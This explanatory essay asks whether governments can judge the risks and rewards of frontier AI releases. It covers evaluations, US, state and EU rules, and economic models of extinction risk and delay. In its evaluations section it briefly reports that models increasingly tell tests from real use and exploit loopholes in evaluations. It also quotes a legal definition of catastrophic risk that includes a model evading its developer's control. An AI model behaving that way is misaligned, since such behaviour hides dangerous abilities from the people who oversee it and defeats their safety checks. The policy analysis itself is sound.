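# Can governments judge the risks and rewards of fast AI development, and do short-term market incentives distort the judgement?

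## What is being decided, and who decides it now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train these models, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They must repeatedly decide whether to train a stronger model, whether to use it internally, and whether to release it. These decisions can lead to faster research and better medicine, but a bad one can seriously harm people who never used the product and had no say in its release.

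Many people want governments to take part in these decisions. Sceptics say officials know too little about the technology to weigh its risks against its rewards. Others distrust the companies, which may rush because they compete for customers and capital. Both doubts are easier to examine for a particular decision.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model that speeds up scientific research and is also very good at finding security flaws in widely used software. Should the developer release it?

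The case is close to a real one. In 2026 Anthropic built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and held back its general release because of its skill at hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organizations in early June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that Anthropic's products are this powerful. But the US government acted on much the same premise that June, when it ordered federal agencies to prioritize their cyber defences and to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

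A general release of the imagined model would have at least these effects:

| Effect | Who gains or suffers | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Research goes faster | Researchers and their employers first, patients and consumers later | Time lost to a delay does not come back |
| Defenders find and repair flaws | Software makers and everyone who runs their software | A repair lasts |
| Attackers find the same flaws | Hospitals, banks, utilities and the people who depend on them | Stolen data stays stolen |
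| Sales and market position improve | The developer, its staff and its investors | Partly, since rivals can catch up |
| The model spreads | Anyone who obtains it | The developer can cut off access on its own servers, but cannot recall a model that it has published for download |

The second and third rows both result from the same ability, finding flaws, so much depends on who gets the model first. If software makers have it some weeks before attackers do, they can repair the worst flaws in advance, which is the reason for limiting a release to trusted partners. But a limited release also makes other researchers wait, along with small organizations that may need the help most.

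The third row also contains what economists call an external harm, which is damage that a company's decision causes to others and that the company does not pay for. In an invented example, an early release earns the developer $100 million, but the resulting attacks cost hospitals $300 million. The company profits, although it and the hospitals together lose $200 million. Benefits can also be external. A developer cannot charge for most of the value of a new medicine that its model helped to find, so a company that considers only its own finances might sometimes release too little or too late.

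### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever makes the decision can err by blocking something safe (a false alarm) or by allowing something harmful (a missed danger). Missed dangers tend to make the news, but the public rarely notices false alarms, because nobody can point to the patient whom an unreleased model would have helped.

Developers and governments rely on evaluations to tell safe models from dangerous ones. Evaluations test what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards work. Testers might give the imagined model the code of a common program and count the exploitable flaws it finds. They often run such tests with the safeguards reduced or removed, to measure what the model can do and not just what it refuses to do.

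Even a good test will flag some safe models and miss some dangerous ones. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones will flag nine of each. A regulator who blocks every flagged model will therefore block nine safe models and let one dangerous model through. Requiring stronger evidence before blocking a model would spare some safe models but let more dangerous ones through, so reducing both errors at once requires a better test.

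The tests may be getting less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. A model can also become more capable after the test is over, so an evaluation that was accurate at release can miss a danger that someone creates later. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how users get more out of an unchanged model by giving it more computing time per answer, connecting it to other tools, or combining it with restricted data. In an example close to the case here, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such system to discover a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Most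 of these authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in where regulation falls, but their point holds regardless.

### Who holds the power in the United States

For now the developer decides. The federal government tests frontier models, but mostly by invitation.

The US government's main civilian tester of AI models is CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department (called CAISI until autumn 2026, and originally the US AI Safety Institute). It works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with it since 2024, renegotiated their own agreements, Tom's Hardware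 reported. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The stated purpose of the agreements is to inform the government and encourage voluntary improvements, and developers can still release a model if they dislike the centre's findings.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump added a second channel through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access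 for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. The order is meant for systems like the imagined model, but every step is optional for the company, and the order expressly creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Outsiders cannot easily judge how the process works, because the White House finalized the framework in August but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

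Six companies then signed a one-page White House Accord on September 29. They promised to set up internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The Accord contains no commitment to early legislation, only a statement that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on December 3, the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

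None of this gives a federal official the power to refuse a release, and bills that would do so are still pending in Congress. But the government issued an order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, so officials can evidently act by other means when they are worried enough.

### What the states require

Binding duties written for frontier developers come from the states, and in December 2026 only California's are in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 (New York Law Journal, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and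 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though some of its main duties don't apply until 2028.

These are mainly disclosure laws. Under SB 53, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This matters because a company can use a powerful model for months without releasing it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The law sets no safety standard. Developers must explain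 whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the bill prescribes no particular standard for those disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

Illinois goes further on checking compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and from January 1, 2028 large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. No other state had required this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. But the auditor judges only whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which largely means whether it has written a framework, followed it and published the right documents. A developer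 could therefore pass by following a weak framework. The penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The higher figure is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which a company counts as large.

Applying the Illinois definitions to the imagined model exposes a gap. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

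- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committed a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A criminal who uses the model to find a flaw and then directs the attack personally seems to fall outside all of these, however large the damage. The definition in *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) follows the same pattern. So the state laws only partly cover the risk that most alarmed Washington in 2026, that of skilled attackers with a much better tool.

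### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has given its officials more authority. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Goemans and colleagues point out that the code of practice accompanying the act also calls for monitoring after release, which partly addresses their concern about models that grow more capable in use.

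Under the timetable in the 2024 regulation, the European Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 chiefly concerned the act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can call on a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer needs no prior approval, so in Europe, too, the company makes the first decision and the regulator may contest it afterwards.

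The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, sometimes before release, but has no power to regulate. It can warn a developer or a minister, but it cannot require a developer to delay a release.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose the developer releases the imagined model, and attackers use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. What went wrong?

Perhaps nobody could have known. The attackers may have combined the model with tools that did not exist during testing, in which case even the best-informed official and the most scrupulous company would have made the same mistake. This possibility raises the question of whether anyone can know the trade-off at all, and hiring more government testers would do little to resolve it.

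Alternatively, the evidence may have existed without reaching officials who could understand it. The developer's staff may have seen the danger in tests they never shared, or a government team may have received the results but lacked the skill to interpret them. The question in this case is whether officials can find out what is knowable, which depends partly on their staff, access and legal authority.

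It is also possible that everyone knew enough, but the company released anyway because a rival was a few weeks behind, or officials kept quiet because they wanted the country to stay ahead. In that case incentives distorted the decision, and better tests alone would not have prevented that.

In much of the public argument, people treat an answer to one of these questions as if it settled another. They often cite deep uncertainty about a model as a reason to leave the decision to its developer, even though the developer faces that uncertainty too. A developer may well know more than any official about its own model and still be the wrong party to decide, since it collects the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm. Just as often, people infer from a company's motive to rush that a government would choose better, which does not follow.

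## Can the benefits and dangers be put on one scale?

Judging whether an AI release is worth its risk means comparing things that have no common unit, such as faster research, stolen data and lost lives. Economists make such comparisons by asking how much of one thing people would give up for another. This method works best when the odds can be estimated from long records, as with road accidents. For frontier AI the odds are guesses, especially for the gravest danger, that AI might one day kill everyone. Some economists have made the calculation anyway, and their results are useful mainly for finding out which guesses most affect the answer.

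### A planner who can switch AI off

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, used a model to study how long society should run an AI that makes people richer but might end the human race. He set out the model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), and then published it in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

In the working paper, a planner acting for everyone picks a number of years, T, for which to run the AI. Each year adds about 10% to consumption and carries a small chance of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which any survivors live at the higher standard for good. The planner picks the T that gives the highest expected welfare:

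expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Jones's example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Years of running the AI | The planner chooses |
| g | Yearly growth in consumption while the AI runs | 10% |
| δ | Yearly chance that the AI kills everyone | 1% or 2% |
| c₀ | Consumption per person at the start | 1 |
| u(c) | Wellbeing, or "utility", from a year at consumption c (death counts as zero) | Depends on γ |
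| γ | Curvature: how fast extra consumption loses its value | 1, 2 or 3 |
| N | Population | Makes no difference |
| ρ | Rate at which the planner discounts the future | Makes no difference |

Here e^(−δT) is the chance that humanity survives, and u(c₀e^(gT)) is each survivor's yearly wellbeing at the new standard of living. Multiplying by N/ρ converts one person's yearly wellbeing into a total for the whole population over all future years. This factor scales gains and losses equally, so it doesn't affect the best T.

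Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. Formally, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c), and u′(c) is the wellbeing that one extra unit of consumption brings. Jones sets v at 6 for the average American, using about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. With a yearly risk of 1%, another year of AI therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and brings 10%, so the planner goes ahead. With a risk of 2% the cost is 12%, and the planner never starts. The answer flips at about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6). Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up".

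A planner who does start will eventually stop, because life gains value relative to consumption as people get richer. At a yearly risk of 1%, the time to stop comes when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends heavily on γ:

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

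When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's numbers, a year at today's consumption is then worth 6 units and a year of infinite consumption is worth 7, so unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth. A planner with those preferences has little reason to risk everyone's life to make people richer.

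The planner also has powers that no government has. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that Jones's model is not strategic, so no rival developer continues developing AI when the planner stops.

### When AI also lengthens life

Jones's second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth rises and the death rate may fall, but there is a one-time chance δ that everybody dies. The planner adopts the AI if δ is below a cutoff:

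δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_AI, m_AI)

U is total discounted wellbeing, g is the growth rate and m the death rate. The subscript 0 marks the world without AI. If a successful AI would make the future twice as good, for instance, the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. Jones's cutoffs are as follows:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
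| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In later slides, Jones (2025) put the cutoff for growth alone at 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3.

Even infinite wealth barely changes how much AI risk a cautious planner will accept, because extra consumption runs into the ceiling on wellbeing. Longer lives change it a great deal, because that ceiling doesn't limit the value of extra years. A person who might die of cancer or of an AI catastrophe cares about the total risk of dying, and will accept a higher risk of one in exchange for a large enough reduction in the other.

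However, the result depends on the generous assumption that AI would halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones does not derive this figure from medical evidence, and compares the outcome with a world in which the death rate never improves. If slower or narrower AI would find the same cures 20 years later, accepting the risk of faster AI only brings them forward by 20 years, so the tolerable risk is smaller. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk, and other economists have modelled this possibility directly.

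### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that society will develop AI regardless and asked how much it should spend to make the technology safer.

The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, a figure that governments use to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US agencies use values of about $10 million or more, according to Jones. On that basis, removing a 1% chance of death is worth

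1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year's US output per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of output. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not argue that this was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the most that a person should pay to remove the entire risk, and real spending might remove only part of it. Jones therefore built a model with these main assumptions:

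- AI carries a 1% chance of extinction, which arrives once, after ten years.
- Money can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- Future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

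| Change | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, equal in size to today's population | 29.5% |

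Jones also ran 10 million combinations of inputs, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

A rough test of whether to spend anything on reducing extinction risk is to multiply three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years available (10), and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP (0.6). Spending is worthwhile only if the product is above 1, and here it is 3. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if money were a fifth as effective, the product would fall below 1 and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

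How much safety spending reduces risk is the least certain of these inputs. Agencies have long experience of valuing lives, but Jones has no data on how much risk a dollar of safety research removes. If spending reached whole percentage points of GDP, useful projects might run out long before the risk was eliminated. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he cannot tell exactly what the right number is. The calculation is better evidence for substantial spending than for the specific figure of 15.8%.

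### Which inputs reverse the answer

Other economists have reached much stricter limits than Jones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assumed that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, discounted the future at 3%, and calculated the highest chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept. It was 45% with γ at 1, 0.28% with γ at 1.5, which they consider realistic, and about 0.001% with γ at 2.

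Much of the gap between this last figure and Jones's 4.9% comes from the value placed on a year of life. Jones chose the scale of wellbeing to match what Americans pay for safety, which makes a year of life worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead measured consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5. Changing only that value to Jones's six raises the tolerable risk in their calculation from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's six has at least some evidence behind it, so the 0.28% deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

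The probability of catastrophe is even harder to estimate. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of about 50%, but those people had chosen to attend.

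Individual estimates span almost the whole range. Growiec and Prettner took theirs from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development:

| Source of the estimate | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests | 0.38% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher and Nobel laureate | 50% |
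| Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues for a global ban | Above 95% |

This spread is partly due to people answering different questions. The researchers' survey counted a permanent loss of human power even if nobody died, and it set no deadline. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered the chance of AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity.

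But much of the disagreement is real. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many machine learning experts have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. According to Growiec and Prettner's summary, the respondents fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent beyond their control. The difference in exposure does not by itself show that the better-informed camp is right. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so familiarity with the arguments may be a result of worry as well as a cause.

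Comparing the researchers' answers with Jones's cutoffs settles very little. With γ at 2, the cutoff is 4.9% if AI only raises growth. The researchers' median of 5% is almost exactly at that cutoff, but their mean of 16.2% is far above it, which would rule out going ahead. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff is 29% and both figures are low enough to proceed. A planner who trusts all respondents equally should use the mean, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability and the mean gives full weight to the highest estimates.

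### Objections to doing the sum

Critics can fairly object that if a formula's inputs are guesses, its result is also a guess, and that giving the result with decimal places makes it look like a finding. Two other objections would remain even with better data.

One concerns people who do not exist yet. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately counted only people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent AI could stop ageing and raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

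(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. A planner who also values future generations has far more to lose, since extinction would prevent all of their lives. In Jones's model, if AI does not lengthen life, the tolerable risk falls towards zero as the planner stops discounting the future. If AI does lengthen life, giving the future more weight has the opposite effect, because future people would enjoy the longer lives as well. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. No measurement can tell an official how much future people should count.

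The other objection is that a total doesn't show who gains and who loses. When γ is 2, Jones's formula implies that a person with half the average American's consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth, while a person with twice the average would accept only 0.8%. At a risk of 2%, only the poorer person would run the AI. This assumes that both of them get the growth. If most of it went to the owners of AI companies, and the poorer person's consumption grew by only 1% a year, that person would accept a risk of no more than 0.4%. A positive total also doesn't compensate the people who lose. For example, a new medicine for patients elsewhere doesn't help a hospital that attackers have shut down. Growiec and Prettner add that the people likely to make the decision, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, seem unusually willing to take existential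 risks.

Defenders of the method reply that refusing to calculate only hides the same assumptions. An official who allows or blocks a release is already acting on a judgement about whether the danger is small enough. Bostrom makes the related point that delay also carries risk, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

Writing the assumptions down does let others see, for example, that an argument for speed depends on AI curing diseases that slower progress would not. But it does not make the result reliable. Some people also reject the calculation because they think it is wrong to impose a chance of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, and no value of γ can represent that objection.

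### Asking how likely the harm would have to be

Official cost-benefit practice has a way to proceed when nobody can estimate a probability. In a break-even analysis, the official works out how likely the harm would have to be for a precaution to pay for itself, and then asks whether the real probability is plausibly higher or lower:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution / (size of the harm × share of it that the precaution prevents)

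Invented figures for the imagined model that is very good at finding security flaws can illustrate the comparison. Limiting its release to trusted partners for three months would cost everyone else $300 million in lost benefits. A major attack would cause $5 billion in damage and 500 deaths, for a total harm of $10 billion at $10 million a life. If three months of repairs would prevent half of that harm, the break-even probability is $300 million divided by $5 billion, or 6%. The delay is then worthwhile whether the chance of an attack is 10% or 40%, so the official doesn't need to know which is right. If repairs would prevent only a tenth of the harm, however, the break-even probability is 30%, and the official should next find out how quickly software makers can repair flaws.

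The method is most helpful when all credible estimates of the risk fall on the same side of the cutoff. For Jones's choice between adopting AI and forgoing it, the cutoff is 4.9%, and serious researchers give estimates well above and well below it. The case for spending on safety holds across more of these estimates. By Jones's rough test, some spending is worthwhile once the risk over the coming decade exceeds about 0.3%, provided that the money reduces risk as effectively as he assumes. Most of the worried experts would put the risk above that level, although a sceptic such as LeCun would not.

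Break-even analysis becomes less useful as the imagined harm grows. If the attack might kill 5 million people instead of 500, the break-even probability for the three-month delay falls from 6% to about 0.001%. No existing test could show that a model's risk is below that level, so an official who takes such a scenario seriously could justify almost any precaution.

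## Deciding before the evidence arrives

An official who cannot tell whether a danger is above or below the break-even point may prefer to wait and find out. But waiting delays the benefits, and the answer may come too late to use.

### Three problems of timing

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". They can act on weak evidence, which may lock in rules that don't work, or wait for strong evidence, which may come too late to protect people from serious harm.

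David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change while it is young, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts the example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by early 2026, so AI is already some way past the stage when it was easiest to change.

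The pacing problem is that law changes more slowly than technology. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and Congress can take that long to pass a single law.

These problems need different remedies. Settling how dangerous a model is would end the evidence dilemma, but Congress might still take years to respond. Being able to legislate in a day wouldn't help Congress know what to write. Even a fast, well-informed government may find that hospitals and banks can no longer do without the technology it wants to restrict. Better tests help with missing evidence, powers granted in advance help with slow legislation, and reversible choices help with entrenchment.

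Collingridge recommended the last of these. He argued that since mistakes are certain, people should keep their options open and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. Economists have tried to put a price on flexibility.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the developer from the earlier example wants to publish its flaw-finding model for download, a step it cannot undo. The model would bring benefits of $100 million a year for two years (all figures here are invented), but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If it is, attackers would also use it to cause $400 million of damage a year. Testers will know whether it is dangerous by the end of the first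 year.

If the developer publishes now, the expected gain each year is $100 million minus 20% of $400 million. That is $20 million a year, or $40 million over both years. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first year. In the second year it publishes only if the model is safe, for an expected gain of 80% of $100 million, or $80 million. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing at once would do more good than harm on average. The delay gives up $20 million in the first year, but it avoids a 20% chance of losing $300 million in the second. Avoiding that risk is worth $60 million, which is the option value.

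Suppose that if the model is dangerous, testers have only a 20% chance of discovering the danger during the year, instead of being certain to. The option value falls to a fifth of $60 million, or $12 million. This is less than the $20 million that the delay costs, so waiting is now the wrong choice. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is right only if the testers' chance of discovering the danger is above one in three.

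Waiting is also wrong if the developer can withdraw the model after release. It could offer the model on its own servers, collect the first year's benefits, and end access if the tests turned out badly.

| Situation | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are certain to reveal a danger, release is permanent | $40 million | $80 million |
| Tests have a 20% chance of revealing a danger, release is permanent | $40 million | $32 million |
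| Tests are certain to reveal a danger, developer can withdraw the model | $100 million | $80 million |

### Spreading a technology gradually

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. An industry should switch once

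yearly gain from switching > μ × λ × η × L

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Current belief that a disaster will ever happen | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly chance that the disaster arrives, if one is coming | 5% |
| η | Chance that the industry cannot switch back | 50% |
| L | Lasting loss to society if it cannot | Varies by industry |

At the start, an industry should switch only if the yearly gain exceeds 0.5% of the lasting loss. After 20 years without such a loss, μ has fallen to about 8% and the threshold to about 0.2%. The safest industries should therefore switch first and the most dangerous last, with adoption starting slowly and speeding up as confidence grows.

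In the paper's example, a technology that raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year should take about 40 years to reach every industry, and one that raises it to 3.8% should take almost 60. According to the paper, the technology that raises growth more should spread more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when future output is growing almost as fast as the planner discounts it.

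The second reason makes the 60-year figure sensitive to small changes in the discount rate. The planner discounts the future at 4%, barely above the growth rate of 3.8%. With a discount rate of 5% and everything else unchanged, the formula gives about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears. The paradox also disappears in industries where the possible damage is smaller than the output. And the model treats a delayed cure as output that arrives later, although a patient who dies in the meantime never receives it.

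The case for starting slowly is more robust than the specific dates, but it concerns where people use a technology, not how fast developers train new models. The paper suggests that regulators who cannot set a separate tax for each industry could bar the new technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough, which would not require anyone to stop research.

### When waiting teaches nothing

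In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that society can't learn about many harms this way. For example, researchers can't find out in a laboratory how students will respond to years of studying with AI. If harms appear only in use, a delay postpones the benefits without revealing anything about the harms.

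Gans used a two-period model in which AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if it is harmful, damage d. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was below b/d, which is 25% with the figures above. If a year of use would expose the harm, and people could then stop, the limit (without discounting) would rise to

2b / (b + d)

or 40%. Between 25% and 40%, society should expect to lose money in the first year and accept the loss as the price of finding out.

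An optimist here is someone who, on present evidence, expects the benefits to exceed the harms. The chance to learn changes the best first step as follows, compared with what it would be if nobody could learn anything.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less, and moderate pessimists try a little |
| Through tests | No change | Optimists adopt less, and pessimists still hold back |

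Delay is therefore worthwhile only when adoption is hard to reverse and people would otherwise have gone ahead. Gans mainly considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and distinguishes these from threats to human survival. Learning through use suits harms that start small and that people can stop, but it is a very bad way to find out whether a model can help someone start a pandemic.

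Laboratory tests can measure how well a frontier model finds software flaws, but its effect on employment will show up only in the economy. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so laboratory evidence may be losing value. That would weaken the case for any delay that does not produce better tests.

### Prepare now, restrict later

One way to keep options open is to build the government's ability to regulate before using it. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, start from four premises:

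- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, or which policies would suit it.
- Governments will have to oversee any technology with such military importance.
- Building a competent regulator takes years.

They conclude from these that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but recruit experts, secure access to information and create flexible legal powers. They would spend almost without limit on these preparations. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could be worth its cost, because so much depends on the other 5%.

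There are objections both to leaving AI to the market and to regulating it strictly today. People who want to leave AI to the market would not say the same about nuclear weapons, and a government that recognizes the risks late is likely to regulate clumsily. People who want strict rules today are relying on predictions, which governments make badly. For example, Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

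This strategy works only if the danger becomes clear in time to use the new powers. Powers broad enough to cover unforeseen dangers are also easier to abuse, so companies may not see them as the negligible burden that Winter and Bullock describe. Croy's complaint about Collingridge also applies, because a government must predict something about AI to know which experts to hire and which powers to create.

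Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They look for measures that would have few downsides, or would clearly help, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. The measures also should not interfere with the spread of existing AI, penalize cautious companies and countries, or create powers that are easy to misuse. The proposals include reporting rules for automated research, more expertise in government, technology for verifying agreements between rivals, and a longer US lead over China. If automated research crossed a danger threshold set in advance, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety and to wider use of existing models. But they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

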